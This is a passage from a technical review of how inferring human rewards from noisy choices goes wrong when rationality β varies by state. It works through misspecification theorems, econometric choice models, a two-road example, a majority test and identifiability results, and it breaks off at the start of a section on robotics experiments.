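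| Policy | True loss | Loss under the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take both x and y | 0 | 0 |
| Take only y | 1 | 1 |
| Take only x | 2 | 0.5 |
| Take neither | 3 | 1.5 |

The true and recovered rewards both favor taking x and y. But the true reward is higher for taking only y than for taking only x, and the recovered reward reverses this order.

This matters when nobody can carry out the optimal policy in full. Suppose an assistant has time to take over only one of the person's two decisions. The person misses x 27% of the time, so taking over the quiet decision gains 0.27 on average. The person misses y 38% of the time, so taking over the noisy decision gains 0.76. Under the recovered reward, taking over the noisy decision appears to gain only 0.19, so the assistant would wrongly take over the quiet one.

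### Which errors leave the ordering intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how wrong the standard choice models can be before they lead to a wrong reward. They assume unlimited data, so the analyst infers a reward that reproduces the person's policy under the assumed choice model. They then ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

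Their Theorem 3.1 shows that an analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will always recover the optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. Any positive β(s) meets this condition, and so does some behavior that no positive β(s) would produce. For example, someone might take the best of three actions 40% of the time, the middle one 25% and the worst 35%. The analyst would rank the worst action above the middle one but still identify the best, because under the softmax rule the most frequent action has the highest value.

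Theorem 3.2 covers the ordering of all policies, and its condition is much stricter. The ordering always survives if and only if the person is also Boltzmann-rational, with a β that is the same in every state but may differ from the one the analyst assumed. The proof has three steps:

1. Two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, by shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward, and by multiplying by a positive number.
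2. For the ordering to survive, the recovered reward must therefore differ from the true one only in these ways.
3. Of these changes, only the multiplication affects softmax choices, and it acts like a change in β. The only error left is a wrong constant β.

If β(s) varies, it multiplies the advantages by different numbers in different states, which none of these changes can do. So if β differs between two states where the person could make a costly mistake, at least one pair of policies will be ranked in the wrong order.

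Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the two results as Theorems 56 and 57. They note that the error in β may depend in any way on the person's reward function as a whole. For example, people who care more about a task may be steadier at it, as long as each person is equally steady in every state. They also prove that no error is safe for an analyst who assumes the person never makes mistakes, even if the analyst only wants the optimal policies.

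These theorems count all swaps as equal failures, whether the two policies are nearly equal or one is far worse. The recovered-advantage formula shows how much the true losses of swapped policies can differ. It multiplies every loss by β(s)/β, so a policy's recovered loss lies between its true loss times the smallest ratio and its true loss times the largest. If the largest β(s) is only 10% above the smallest, two policies can swap places only if their true losses are within 10% of each other. In the example with x and y, β varies fourfold, so policies can swap even if one loses almost four times as much as the other.

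Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the quiet and noisy states come up equally often whatever the person does, the distance between the true reward and the constant-β fit is about 0.32. Other errors can do more harm, and Skalse and Abate conclude that even a slight error in the choice model can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

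Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing the better option in some state are 0.01, so they choose it 50.25% of the time. A slight habit of pressing the left-hand button could lower this to 49.75%, and the analyst would then infer the opposite preference. If this were the only state, the distance between the true and inferred rewards would be 1, the maximum. Log-odds this small are most likely in very noisy states. In theory, a positive β(s) preserves the ordering of the options there, but measuring that ordering takes many choices, and a small bias that the model leaves out can reverse the inferred ordering.

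The guarantee about optimal policies applies only to the environment in which the analyst observed the choices, with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard choice models can guarantee the right optimal policy once the environment changes, even if the choice model is correct. Offering x against y changes the environment in this way, so the recovered reward can give the right policy for the two original states but the wrong answer to the new choice.

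The guarantee also fails for people who follow the maximum causal entropy model, in which they get a bonus for spreading their choices out. Such a person may take a worse action most of the time because it keeps more options open, as in the earlier two-path example. An analyst who correctly assumes this model can still get the ordering right with the wrong weight on the bonus, but only if the true weight is the same in every state.

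If the weight varies, the recovered reward can even have the wrong best policy. Suppose the person first chooses, with β = 1, between going to the noisy state and taking a sure reward of 3. With β = 0.25 in the noisy state, the weight on the bonus there is 4, and the state is worth 4 × log(exp(0.5) + 1), or about 3.9 including the bonus. The person goes there 71% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that y is worth 0.5 and the sure reward only about 0.08. The recovered reward therefore favors going to the noisy state and taking y, which is actually worth 2, over the sure reward of 3.

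### When only the sign is known

Econometricians reached a related result by assuming less about the noise. In Charles Manski's model from the 1970s and 1980s, a person chooses option a over option b if a's reward minus b's, plus a random error, is at least zero. The error can follow almost any distribution, and the distribution can change from state to state, but the median error must be zero in every state. The person then chooses a more than half the time if a has the higher reward, half the time if the rewards are equal, and less than half the time if a has the lower reward. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) adds the technical condition that the error's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing around zero.

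When noise can vary by state, the choices in a single state reveal only the sign of the reward gap between the two options. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) shows that, leaving aside shares of exactly 0, one half or 1, any set of choice shares fits Manski's model if the better option always gets more than half. A share of 51% and a share of 99% therefore give the same information about the gap, because noise could account for the whole difference between them.

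The condition has to be about the median error. If it only required the mean error to be zero, choices would reveal nothing about the reward, as Walker (2024) notes in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Maximum Score Problem*. Suppose option a is better by 1, and the error is −1.5 with probability 80% and +6 with probability 20%. The mean error is zero, but the person chooses the worse option 80% of the time.

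Inattention can also lead people to choose the worse option most of the time. Komarova considers people who notice only a with probability g₁ and only b with probability g₀. For them, a is better when its share exceeds ½ + ½(g₁ − g₀). In the noisy state, the person took y 62% of the time. If they overlooked the alternative 30% of the time and never overlooked y, the threshold would be 65%, so y would be the worse option. Assuming that β(s) is positive rules out this kind of systematic error, but the choice shares can't confirm that assumption.

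### Khan's equivalence

With two options, the softmax rule is a logit model. A probit model is nearly the same but uses normally distributed errors. In *Distribution free estimation of heteroskedastic binary response models using Probit/Logit criterion functions*, Khan (2013) used the fact that Manski's model is observationally equivalent to a probit or logit whose noise can vary freely with the state. This means that either model can produce any choice shares the other can. Walker states this formally for the probit, using Khan's theorem and an earlier lemma of Manski's.

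We can check the equivalence directly for the logit. The logistic error behind the softmax rule is symmetric around zero, so its median is zero for any positive β(s), and Manski's condition holds. In the other direction, take any state in which Manski's model gives option a a share p and a reward gap g. Then set

β(s) = log [p / (1 − p)] / g

This β(s) is positive because the log-odds and the gap have the same sign, and the softmax rule with this β(s) gives a share of p. If the gap is zero, the share is one half and any β(s) works. The argument holds only if shares are strictly between 0 and 1 and equal one half only when the gap is zero. Walker ensures both by assuming that the error's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing everywhere.

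The formula also shows that a fitted β(s) may not measure how noisy a person is. Komarova describes someone who sometimes flips a coin and otherwise takes the better option. If they flip a coin 54% of the time, they take the better option 73% of the time, whatever the size of the gap. Fitting the softmax rule gives β(s) = 1 where the gap is 1, 0.5 where it is 2 and 0.25 where it is 4. The person is equally careless in all three states, but β(s) falls because softmax with a fixed β predicts fewer mistakes as the gap grows, and this person's error rate stays the same.

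The equivalence may seem to leave an analyst with nothing but signs. But if the same reward weights apply in every state, signs from many states can reveal the weights' relative sizes. Suppose someone offers the person varying amounts of x against one unit of y, and β(s) differs from one offer to the next:

| Units of x offered against one unit of y | β(s) | Chance of taking y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 56% |
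| 1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 | any | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% |

The chance of taking y passes 50% at two units of x for any positive β(s), which shows that y is worth two units of x. Because the noise also changes as the amount of x rises, the chance doesn't fall steadily, but it still passes 50% at the same point. Finding this value requires offers close to the point of indifference. With only the offers of one and three units, the analyst would know only that y is worth between one and three units of x.

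Khan turned this into a practical method, and Blevins and Khan (2013), in *Distribution-Free Estimation of Heteroskedastic Binary Response Models in Stata*, show how to run it. Their program fits a probit that multiplies the reward gap by a positive function of the state's features, which serves as β(s). It estimates this function and the reward weights together. Because the overall scale is still unknown, it fixes one weight at 1.

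One demonstration used 2,000 simulated choices with noise that varied strongly with the features. The program estimated one of the remaining weights, whose true value was 0.3, at 0.289 with a standard error of 0.041. With a more flexible noise function, the estimate was 0.306, but the standard error roughly doubled to 0.088. Standard maximum likelihood, which assumes constant noise, is generally inconsistent in this setting, so it can converge to the wrong weights however much data it gets.

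Allowing the noise to vary freely makes learning slower. For a reasonably smooth noise function, the error in Khan's estimates shrinks in proportion to the number of choices to the power −2/5, compared with −1/2 for standard methods, so halving the error takes nearly six times as much data instead of four times. Predicting choice shares is harder still because they depend on the noise function. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (2013) explains that those predictions improve more slowly with data the more features the noise can depend on.

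All of this assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features. If it isn't, a free β(s) can hide the error.

### Three or more options

With two options, a's share of choices is either above or below a single threshold. Adding a third option, c, complicates this because the shares of a and b then also depend on how often c beats each.

Manski showed that if the errors on all the options in a state are independent draws from the same distribution, the option with the higher value is still chosen more often. Later work relaxed this condition to allow correlated errors, as long as swapping the errors of any two options leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The softmax rule with β(s) meets both conditions, because all the options in a state share one β.

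But noise can also differ between options in the same state. Suppose a person knows option a well and values it at exactly 1. Options b and c are unfamiliar and worth 0 on average, but the person's impression of each varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10. In a choice between a and b, the person takes a 54% of the time, so the majority choice is correct. When all three are available, the person takes a only if b and c both seem worth less than 1, which happens 29% of the time. The person takes b and c about 35% of the time each, and so chooses the best option least often.

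Komarova proves that if the errors can differ between options in this way, no single rule for inferring a ranking from the shares works for every error distribution. Limited attention causes a similar problem. In one of Komarova's examples, people notice all three options 80% of the time, only options 1 and 3 18% of the time, only 2 and 3 1.5% of the time, and only 1 and 2 0.5% of the time. They always choose the best option they notice. If 16% choose option 1, 12.8% choose option 2 and 71.2% choose option 3, they may value option 1 above option 2 or the reverse, depending on the distribution of the errors.

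Some kinds of inattention still allow a ranking to be inferred from choices. Komarova shows that if people sometimes notice all three options, and are as likely to notice only 1 and 3 as only 2 and 3, a simple linear rule can rank options 1 and 2 for every error distribution. The example doesn't meet this balance condition, since the two chances are 18% and 1.5%. Such conditions become more restrictive as the number of options grows.

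An analyst who assumes more about the errors can still recover the ranking. Komarova's Theorems 7 and 8 allow the scale of the errors to vary by state, provided that it changes by the same factor for every option and the shape of the joint distribution stays the same. The choice shares then determine the differences in value divided by that factor, and therefore the ranking. Theorem 7 covers people with limited attention, provided that swapping the errors of any two options leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Theorem 8 covers people who notice every option. It allows the errors on some pairs of options to be more closely correlated than on others but, like Theorem 7, requires every option's error to have the same distribution. So neither theorem covers the example with one familiar and two unfamiliar options. The reciprocal of the common factor plays the same role as β(s), so the analyst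 still can't compare the sizes of gaps in different states without further information.

To use either theorem, the analyst must know the shape of the error distribution or determine it separately, and the shape must be the same in every state. If the errors on b and c are closely correlated in one state and independent in another, no common factor can account for the change, and the same shares may again fit opposite rankings. If people have limited attention, the analyst must also know or separately determine how often they notice each set of options.

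## How variable noise improves the fit of a wrong reward

Most results on state-dependent noise, including those of Skalse and Abate, assume that the analyst's reward can take any values needed to fit the choices. In practice, analysts pick a form for the reward in advance, often a weighted sum of a few recorded features. If people care about something this form leaves out, the reward is misspecified. When β must be the same in every state, a misspecified reward usually fits badly, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong. When β(s) can vary, the fit can improve a great deal even though the reward is just as wrong.

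### An example with two roads

Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and the analyst's reward counts only travel time. Option 1 is ten minutes faster, which counts as one unit of reward. In state A, both roads run inland, and drivers take option 1 on 90 of 100 trips. In state B, the slower road follows the coast and drivers like the view, so they take option 1 on only 20 of 100 trips. The assumed reward is one unit higher for option 1 in both states, so it ranks the roads correctly in A but incorrectly in B.

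| Model | Fitted β | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice is a coin flip | 0 | −138.6 |
| Time-only reward, one β | 0.2 | −137.6 |
| Time-only reward, separate β(s) of at least 0 | 2.2 in A, 0 in B | −101.8 |
| Reward corrected in B, one β | 1.7 | −84.5 |

With one β, the model has to give both states the same prediction. Its best fit is the overall share of option 1, 55%, which is barely better than a coin flip. With a separate β(s) for each state, the model can predict 90% in A. Fitting B would require a probability below 50% for option 1, which no β(s) of at least 0 can produce, so the best prediction there is 50%.

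The second noise parameter raises the log-likelihood by 35.8. Of this, 29.3 comes from A, where the noise parameter no longer has to fit B too, and only 6.5 comes from B. The common penalties for extra parameters are all much smaller than this gain. For instance, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalty for one more parameter is about 2.6 when there are 200 choices.

Held-out choices from the same two states don't reveal the problem either. If drivers keep taking option 1 on 90% of A trips and 20% of B trips, separate β(s) will again improve the log-likelihood of 200 new choices by 35.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. The predictions do improve, because drivers are more predictable in A than the model with one β implies. But the reward is unchanged, so a route planner that used it would still send everyone in B down the inland road, which 80% of drivers avoid.

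The corrected reward prefers the coast road by one unit in B. It fits better by 17.3 than the time-only reward with separate β(s), and uses one fewer noise parameter. Any sensible model comparison that includes it would therefore select it. An analyst who compared only the first three models would choose the third and might report that drivers choose at random when one of the roads runs along the coast.

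### Why the fit moves error into the noise

The gradients of the log-likelihood, meaning its slopes with respect to each parameter, show how this happens. The log-probability of choosing action a in state s is

log P(a | s) = β(s) Q(s,a) − log Σ exp(β(s) Q(s,a′))

Differentiating the last term with respect to β(s) gives the average of Q over all the actions, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The slope for one choice is therefore

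slope for β(s) = Q(s,a) − Σ P(a′ | s) Q(s,a′)

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β(s) is the value of the chosen action minus the expected value under the model. If people's choices score lower than expected under the assumed reward, the slope is negative and the fit lowers β(s). This happens whether the cause is carelessness or a feature missing from the reward.

Let θ be any parameter of the reward, such as the weight on travel time. The same steps give

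slope for θ = β(s) × [∂Q(s,a)/∂θ − Σ P(a′ | s) ∂Q(s,a′)/∂θ]

The bracket compares the chosen action with the model's expectation, and β(s) multiplies the whole of it. A state with a low β(s) therefore has little influence on the reward, and a state with β(s) = 0 has none. (Both formulas hold for one-off choices and for Boltzmann-rational people. In the maximum causal entropy model, Q also depends on β, which adds further terms.)

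When β(B) = 1, the model expects drivers in B to take option 1 on 73 of 100 trips, but they take it on only 20, so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β(B) is −53. The slope is still −30 at β(B) = 0, so the fit lowers β(B) to its limit of zero. The data from B also affect the time weight. With β = 1 in both states, A contributes a slope of 17, which raises the weight, and B contributes −53, which lowers it. Once β(B) reaches zero, B no longer affects the weight, and the fitted value is the one that best fits A.

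Downweighting noisy states is correct when the noise is real, because erratic choices carry less information about what people value. It does harm when the noise estimate is high because the reward is wrong, since the fit then gives less weight to the states that could show what the reward is missing. The same would happen in a language model's reward model if it fitted a separate noise scale to each prompt.

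The search can even go wrong when the right reward is available. Suppose the analyst gives B its own reward gap, g, which may be positive or negative. The slope for g is β(B) times the difference between the observed and expected counts, and the slope for β(B) is g times the same difference. If the search moves both parameters in small steps proportional to their slopes, g² and β(B)² change by equal amounts, so g² − β(B)² stays constant. The outcome then depends on where the search starts:

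| Starting point | Where the search ends | Log-likelihood in B |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1.5, β(B) = 1 | g = 1.12, β(B) = 0 | −69.3 |
| g = 1, β(B) = 1.5 | g = −0.95, β(B) = 1.46 | −50.0 |

In the first row, β(B) reaches zero before g does. The slope for g is then also zero, and the search stops with a reward that still ranks the inland road higher. In the second row, g crosses zero first and the search finds the right order.

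Many programs avoid the dead end by searching over the logarithm of β(s), which keeps β(s) positive. The reward in B then always recovers eventually, but this may take a very long time. If g starts at 4, β(B) shrinks by a factor of about 3,000 by the time g reaches zero, and the correction slows by the same factor.

### The same effect in regression

Researchers who train neural networks to predict quantities met this problem earlier. A network can predict both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, so that it reports how uncertain each prediction is. For an observed value y, training usually minimizes

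½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The gradient of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ². The variance grows where squared errors exceed it, which reduces the influence of those errors on the mean. The factor 1/σ² plays the same role as β(s) in the choice model.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine curve with very little noise. With ordinary least squares, which ignores variance, the network fit the curve in about 100,000 updates. When it also learned the variance, it still fit part of the curve badly after 10 million updates and predicted high noise there. It had fit other stretches early, and the predicted variance there shrank, which gave those stretches still more weight. Training proceeded as if it drew points from the badly fitted stretch about a hundred times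 less often than uniform sampling would.

They also trained networks to predict how objects move when a simulated robot pushes them. The standard method predicted most cases accurately and assigned high uncertainty to a small group. These were the cases that mattered most, in which the objects interacted in non-trivial ways.

Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing gradients. A power of 0 gives the standard method, and a power of 1 trains the mean exactly as least squares does. In one of the object-pushing tasks, a power of 0.5 cut the typical prediction error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 and raised the held-out log-likelihood.

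Later papers disagree about how common the problem is. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same cycle, in which training compensates for a poor mean by raising the variance instead of improving the mean, and notes that this can't happen in a model with constant variance. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same slopes for data in which some target values are rare. *Halo* (2026), however, presents evidence that learning the noise scale improves time-series forecasts, even for users who need only a single predicted value.

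In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks until the mean stopped improving and mostly did not see the problem. On a set of molecular properties, the standard method predicted some means better than a constant-variance network did and others up to about 7% worse. They were more troubled that large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives the variance toward zero and makes the network far too confident about new data. They therefore train the mean first, freeze it, and fit the variance on held-out data.

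An analyst could do the same with choices, by fitting the reward with a single β and adding β(s) afterwards. If the reward has a free gap in B, this works well, because the first step finds a β of 2.2 and a gap of −0.63, leaving nothing for β(s) to explain. If the reward depends only on time, it doesn't help, because the second step leads to the same values of 2.2 and 0 and the same wrong reward. The regression papers mostly study networks that could represent the right curve but whose training didn't find it, whereas a better search can't correct a misspecified reward.

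Penalties on complexity can produce the same result even when the search succeeds. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) varied how heavily they penalized the mean and the variance. At one extreme, the network fitted every training point and estimated no noise, while at the other it predicted a constant and attributed all remaining variation to noise. The change between these extremes was often abrupt. They also proved that penalizing only the mean or only the variance leaves the training objective without a minimum.

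That proof doesn't apply to choice models, because the log-likelihood of choices cannot exceed zero, but the balance between penalties still matters. Suppose the analyst allows a coast feature but puts a penalty of 20 on using it and none on varying β(s). Using the feature would raise the log-likelihood from −101.8 to −82.5. This gain of 19.3 is less than the penalty, so the penalized fit leaves the feature out and sets β(B) to zero.

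### The majority test

When there are two options and β(s) can't be negative, variable noise can lower the predicted probability of the higher-reward option to 50%, but no further. If drivers had the time-only reward and chose at random in B, the probability of their taking option 1 on 20 or fewer of 100 trips would be about 6 in 10 billion. Any positive β(B) would make this even less likely. So the choices in B refute the time-only reward, even though variable noise improved its fit.

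This gives a test that doesn't require an alternative reward:

1. Fit the reward, and note which option it ranks higher in each state.
2. Count how often people chose that option.
3. Where it got less than half of the choices, compute the probability of a count that low if the true share were 50%.
4. Reject the reward if this probability is below a threshold, such as 5% divided by the number of states tested.

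With one state and 100 choices, the test rejects the reward if people chose its preferred option 41 times or fewer. With 50 states, the limit falls to 34 because some low counts will occur by chance. The analyst should use held-out choices for these counts.

In a single state with two options, a free β(s) can match any choice share above one half for the option with the higher reward, so no stricter test is possible. Many wrong rewards therefore pass, including any that gets the sign of the reward gap right but its size wrong.

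The test also depends on the analyst separating the states correctly. If the records don't show which trips offered a coast road, A and B merge into one state in which drivers took option 1 on 110 of 200 trips, and the time-only reward passes because option 1 has a 55% majority. If drivers kept choosing option 1 at the same rate in each state, coast trips could make up as much as 57% of the total before option 1 lost its majority.

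The test needs a lot of data when choices split almost evenly. If the true share of the preferred option is 20%, fewer than 20 choices are usually enough to reject the reward. If the share is 48%, the test needs about 3,900 choices for an 80% chance of rejecting the reward.

Mixed populations can hide disagreement in the same way as pooled states. Suppose 60% of drivers prefer option 1, 40% prefer option 2, and everyone takes their preferred road 90% of the time. Option 1 then gets 58% of the choices. The fitted β(s) is only 0.32, which makes these consistent drivers look erratic, and the reward is wrong for 40% of them. Testing each driver separately can reveal this, even with few choices. A driver choosing at random would pick option 1 on only one of ten trips about 1% of the time, so that record suggests a preference for option 2.

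With more than two actions, the analyst can test any pair by counting only the choices of those two. But 100 actions form 4,950 pairs. Once the analyst corrects for that many tests, a pair chosen fewer than 17 times in total can't lead to a rejection, even if every choice went to the lower-ranked action. In tasks such as moving a robot arm, people rarely repeat exactly the same path, so there may be no counts to compare.

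A coarser check compares the average reward of the actions people chose in a state with the plain average over all available actions. If the chosen actions average less, the slope for β(s) is negative at β(s) = 0, so the best β(s) is zero. If the shortfall is also too large to be chance, the reward is wrong. This check needs only one test per state but misses many errors. For example, suppose the reward is 2, 1 and 0 for three roads, and drivers choose them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. The chosen roads average 1.1, which is above the plain average of 1, so the check finds no error even though drivers clearly prefer the second road to the first.

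Testing pairs can also reject a correct reward if some options in a state are noisier than others, as in the earlier example with one familiar and two unfamiliar options. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) describe similar cases in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* but say they know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

### Mapping the noise and testing new states

The majority test examines one state at a time. A map of the fitted β(s) against features of the states can show a pattern across them. Suppose the analyst collects trips with different lengths of coast on the slower road, and that each extra mile lowers drivers' log-odds of taking the faster road by the same amount:

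| Miles of coast on the slower road | Share taking the faster road | Fitted β(s), at least 0 | Fitted β(s), no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state A) | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 38% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 16 (state B) | 20% | 0 | −1.4 |

Only the last two rows can fail the majority test, but β(s) already falls steadily across the first three as the coast gets longer, which suggests that the reward should include the coast. With 100 trips in each state, the standard errors of these three values are between 0.2 and 0.35, so the overall decline is too large to be chance. Without the limit at zero, β(s) follows a straight line into negative values, whereas carelessness alone could only bring it close to zero.

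A map of the fitted β(s) can't show by itself that the reward is missing a feature, because real noise may vary with the same feature. Drivers may find it hard to weigh scenery against time and so choose less consistently when a coast road is available. The analyst should also compare states with similar assumed reward gaps, because the fitted β(s) can fall as the gap grows even if people's carelessness doesn't change. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a low fitted β as a warning that a robot's reward is missing something, though they acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise.

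A transfer test can separate the two explanations. The analyst looks for a new state in which their predictions differ, and writes those down before collecting any choices. Let state C be like B, except that the 16 miles of coast are on the faster road. If a coast road makes drivers choose at random, they will take the faster road about 50% of the time. If they like the coast, the log-odds of taking the faster road are 2.2 for the time saved plus 3.6 for the coast, which gives a probability of 99.7%. On 100 trips by drivers who like the coast, the random-choice model would score −69.3 and the model with a coast feature about −2 on average.

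The analyst must predict β(C) from the features of the state rather than fit it to the new choices. If C gets its own fitted β, the time-only reward will match the new choices perfectly, with a β of 5.8. It will pass the majority test as well, because it ranks the faster road first in C.

C differs from A and B only in what the two roads offer. In tasks with many steps, a new environment may also change where actions lead. Skalse and Abate's results on transfer mean that a prediction can then fail even if the choice model is right, so such a failure doesn't show that the noise was compensating for an error in the reward.

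### Negative β and unrestricted noise

All of these tests rely on limits on the noise. If β(s) can be negative, its best value in B is −1.39. The time-only reward then predicts option 1 on exactly 20% of B trips, and the total log-likelihood is −82.5, the highest possible for any model that assigns the same choice probabilities to every trip in a state. Under this model, drivers in B want to save time but usually pick the slower road.

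The time-only reward now fits slightly better than the corrected reward with one β, which scores −84.5. Which reward a model comparison favors depends on the penalty for the extra parameter. The penalty is 1 under the Akaike information criterion, which favors the time-only reward, and 2.6 under BIC, which favors the corrected one. If the corrected reward also gets a separate β(s) for each state, it too reaches −82.5. Reversing the signs of both the gap and β(B) leaves their product unchanged, so no number of further choices in B could distinguish the two models.

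Allowing only positive β isn't enough if the shape of the noise is unrestricted. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved this in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* for a popular model of games, in which each player usually but not always picks the best action given how the others actually behave. Like the random utility model, it adds a hidden influence to the payoff of each action. Economists had found that it fitted many laboratory games very well, and some proposed it as the new standard of comparison.

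Haile and colleagues showed that a good fit to one game means little unless the analyst restricts the hidden influences in advance. For any game with finitely many actions and any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some hidden influences with mean zero make those probabilities an equilibrium. This holds even if the influences must be independent of each other, or if they must instead have the same distribution but may depend on each other. Stronger restrictions do rule out some behavior. One is that the influences are both independent and identically distributed, as in the softmax rule. A weaker one is that swapping the influences on any two actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

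The result also covers a single person's choices. A construction by Goeree and colleagues illustrates this in B, where the time-only reward puts option 1 ahead by one unit. Suppose option 1 has no hidden influence, and the hidden influence on option 2 is +2 with probability 80% and −8 otherwise, so its mean is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. Option 2 comes out ahead whenever its influence is +2, so drivers take it 80% of the time.

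Two influences with identical distributions can produce the same result. For example, the influence on option 1 could be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10, and the influence on option 2 could be that number plus 2, with 10 subtracted if the sum exceeds 10. Both influences are then spread evenly between 0 and 10, but option 2's is larger by 2 in 80% of draws, which is enough to overcome the gap of one unit.

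Experimenters usually know the payoffs in their games, so for them the theorem is about whether data can contradict the model. It is more serious for anyone trying to infer rewards. Haile and colleagues point out that if every reward is compatible with every set of choice probabilities, behavior in a single game reveals nothing about unknown payoffs.

Goeree and colleagues replied to an earlier draft, so their paper has the earlier date. They accepted the mathematics but argued that economists had always imposed sensible restrictions, which they proposed making explicit. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. Raising an action's payoff must raise its probability if the other payoffs stay the same. An action with a higher expected payoff must be more likely than one with a lower expected payoff. They call this last condition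 monotonicity, and the majority test is based on it.

These conditions rule out many choice probabilities in some games. In one of their examples, one player wants to match the other's choice, and the second player wants to avoid a match. The first player wins 9 for matching on one side, wins 1 for matching on the other, and loses 1 for any mismatch. Monotonicity alone excludes five sixths of all possible combinations of choice probabilities in this game. In a one-person choice between two options, it excludes half of the possible shares, including the 20% in B.

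Haile and colleagues suggest holding the distribution of the hidden influences fixed while the payoffs change, an assumption they call invariance. It would refute the time-only reward whatever the shape of the noise. The reward gap is the same in A and B, so any fixed distribution predicts the same share of option 1 in both, but the observed shares are 90% and 20%. Invariance also implies that an option's share can't fall when only its own payoff rises or when another option is removed.

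Invariance may be too strict an assumption for real people. Many papers fitted a new noise parameter to each version of a game, which gives up this source of evidence. According to Haile and colleagues, one formal test rejected a fixed noise distribution, another study found that it predicted poorly across games, and others found that the noise changed as players gained experience. A violation could therefore mean that the noise changed, not that the reward is wrong.

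Later work has looked for tests that need fewer assumptions. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, use restrictions that link behavior across games without specifying the shape of the noise. For two games, the basic restriction is that the sum, over a player's actions, of each action's change in expected payoff times its change in probability can't be negative. This is because actions that gain in payoff must on the whole be chosen more often. Goeree, Holt and colleagues, in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, address the same concern with a model that predicts a set of possible outcomes without assuming a particular formula for the noise.

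### Splitting behavior into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the most general case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner may be perfectly rational, noisy, biased or perverse. The softmax rule with a given β(s) is one such planner.

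They first show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. An assistant that knows only the policy therefore can't rule out any reward. They then use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Results of this kind usually lose their force once the analyst prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. For any policy, three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible:

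- The person values nothing, and the planner simply outputs the policy.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner maximizes immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and the planner minimizes immediate reward.

They also show that any explanation has a reversed twin of almost the same length. If a planner and a reward produce the observed policy, so do the opposite reward and a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives. The two reversals add very little to the program. In the softmax model, the twin is the opposite reward with a negative β everywhere. It makes the same predictions in every state, so even a transfer test can't distinguish the two.

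The two roads show why simplicity gives little basis for choosing between explanations. Drivers may prefer the coast road in B, or they may always prefer the faster road but choose against that preference in B. Each explanation needs one exception for B, and the exception takes about as long to write down in the reward as in the planner.

Parts of the argument are less firm than the proofs. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann must assume a "reasonable" one that can express operations such as reversal briefly. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanations people would accept are much longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a realistic account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a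 full account would have to give the size of that effect for each product and person.

People nevertheless routinely infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These can't be learned from observed behavior. Requiring β(s) to be at least 0 is one such assumption, because it rules out people systematically choosing what they like less. Under this assumption, 80 coast trips out of 100 are strong evidence that drivers prefer the coast road in B. If β(s) could be negative, the same trips would be equally compatible with drivers who prefer the faster road and keep avoiding it.

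## Fitted rationality in reward-learning experiments

Most experiments that compare a fitted β with a fixed one come from robotics. The main ones date from 2020 to 2022 and use small tasks, such as crossing a colored grid or moving a cup with a robot arm. The experimenters either simulated the participants or told real ones what to aim for, so they knew the true reward and could check whether fitting β brought the recovered reward closer to it, which a log-likelihood can't show.

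### Calibrating β on a known reward

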